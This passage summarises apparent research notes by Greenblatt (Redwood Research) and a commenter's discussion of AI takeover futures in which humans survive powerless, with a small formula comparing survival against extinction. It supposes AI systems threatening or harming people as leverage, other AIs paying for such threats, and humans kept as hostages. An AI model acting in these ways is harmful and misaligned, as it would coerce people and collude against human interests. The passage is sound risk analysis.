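In his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt describes how threats could make survival worse than death. An AI might harm people to put pressure on someone who cared about them, or because another AI paid it to carry out such a threat. These threats would work only if some powerful party cared what happened to people. The same concern would give outsiders a reason to pay for people's survival, so it could make people useful as hostages even though it might also save them.

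Greenblatt thinks that if training left an AI with strange preferences about people, the future could be somewhat worse than an empty universe, though probably far less bad than one designed to maximize suffering. A commenter on Christiano's estimates pointed out that futures in which people survive without hope of recovery range from something like Orwell's *1984* to deliberate torture, and asked how likely each was. The commenter also wanted to distinguish futures people could escape by dying from those in which an AI kept them alive against their will.

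Even a small chance of the worst futures could outweigh the benefit of survival. Suppose that they are *k* times as bad as ordinary survival without power is good, and that a share *q* of the futures in which people survive are like this. Survival is then worse than extinction on average when:

*q* > 1 / (1 + *k*)

If *k* is 100, this happens once *q* is above about 1%. Greenblatt gives no estimate of *q*, but he thinks an AI is unlikely to actively want to harm or kill people.
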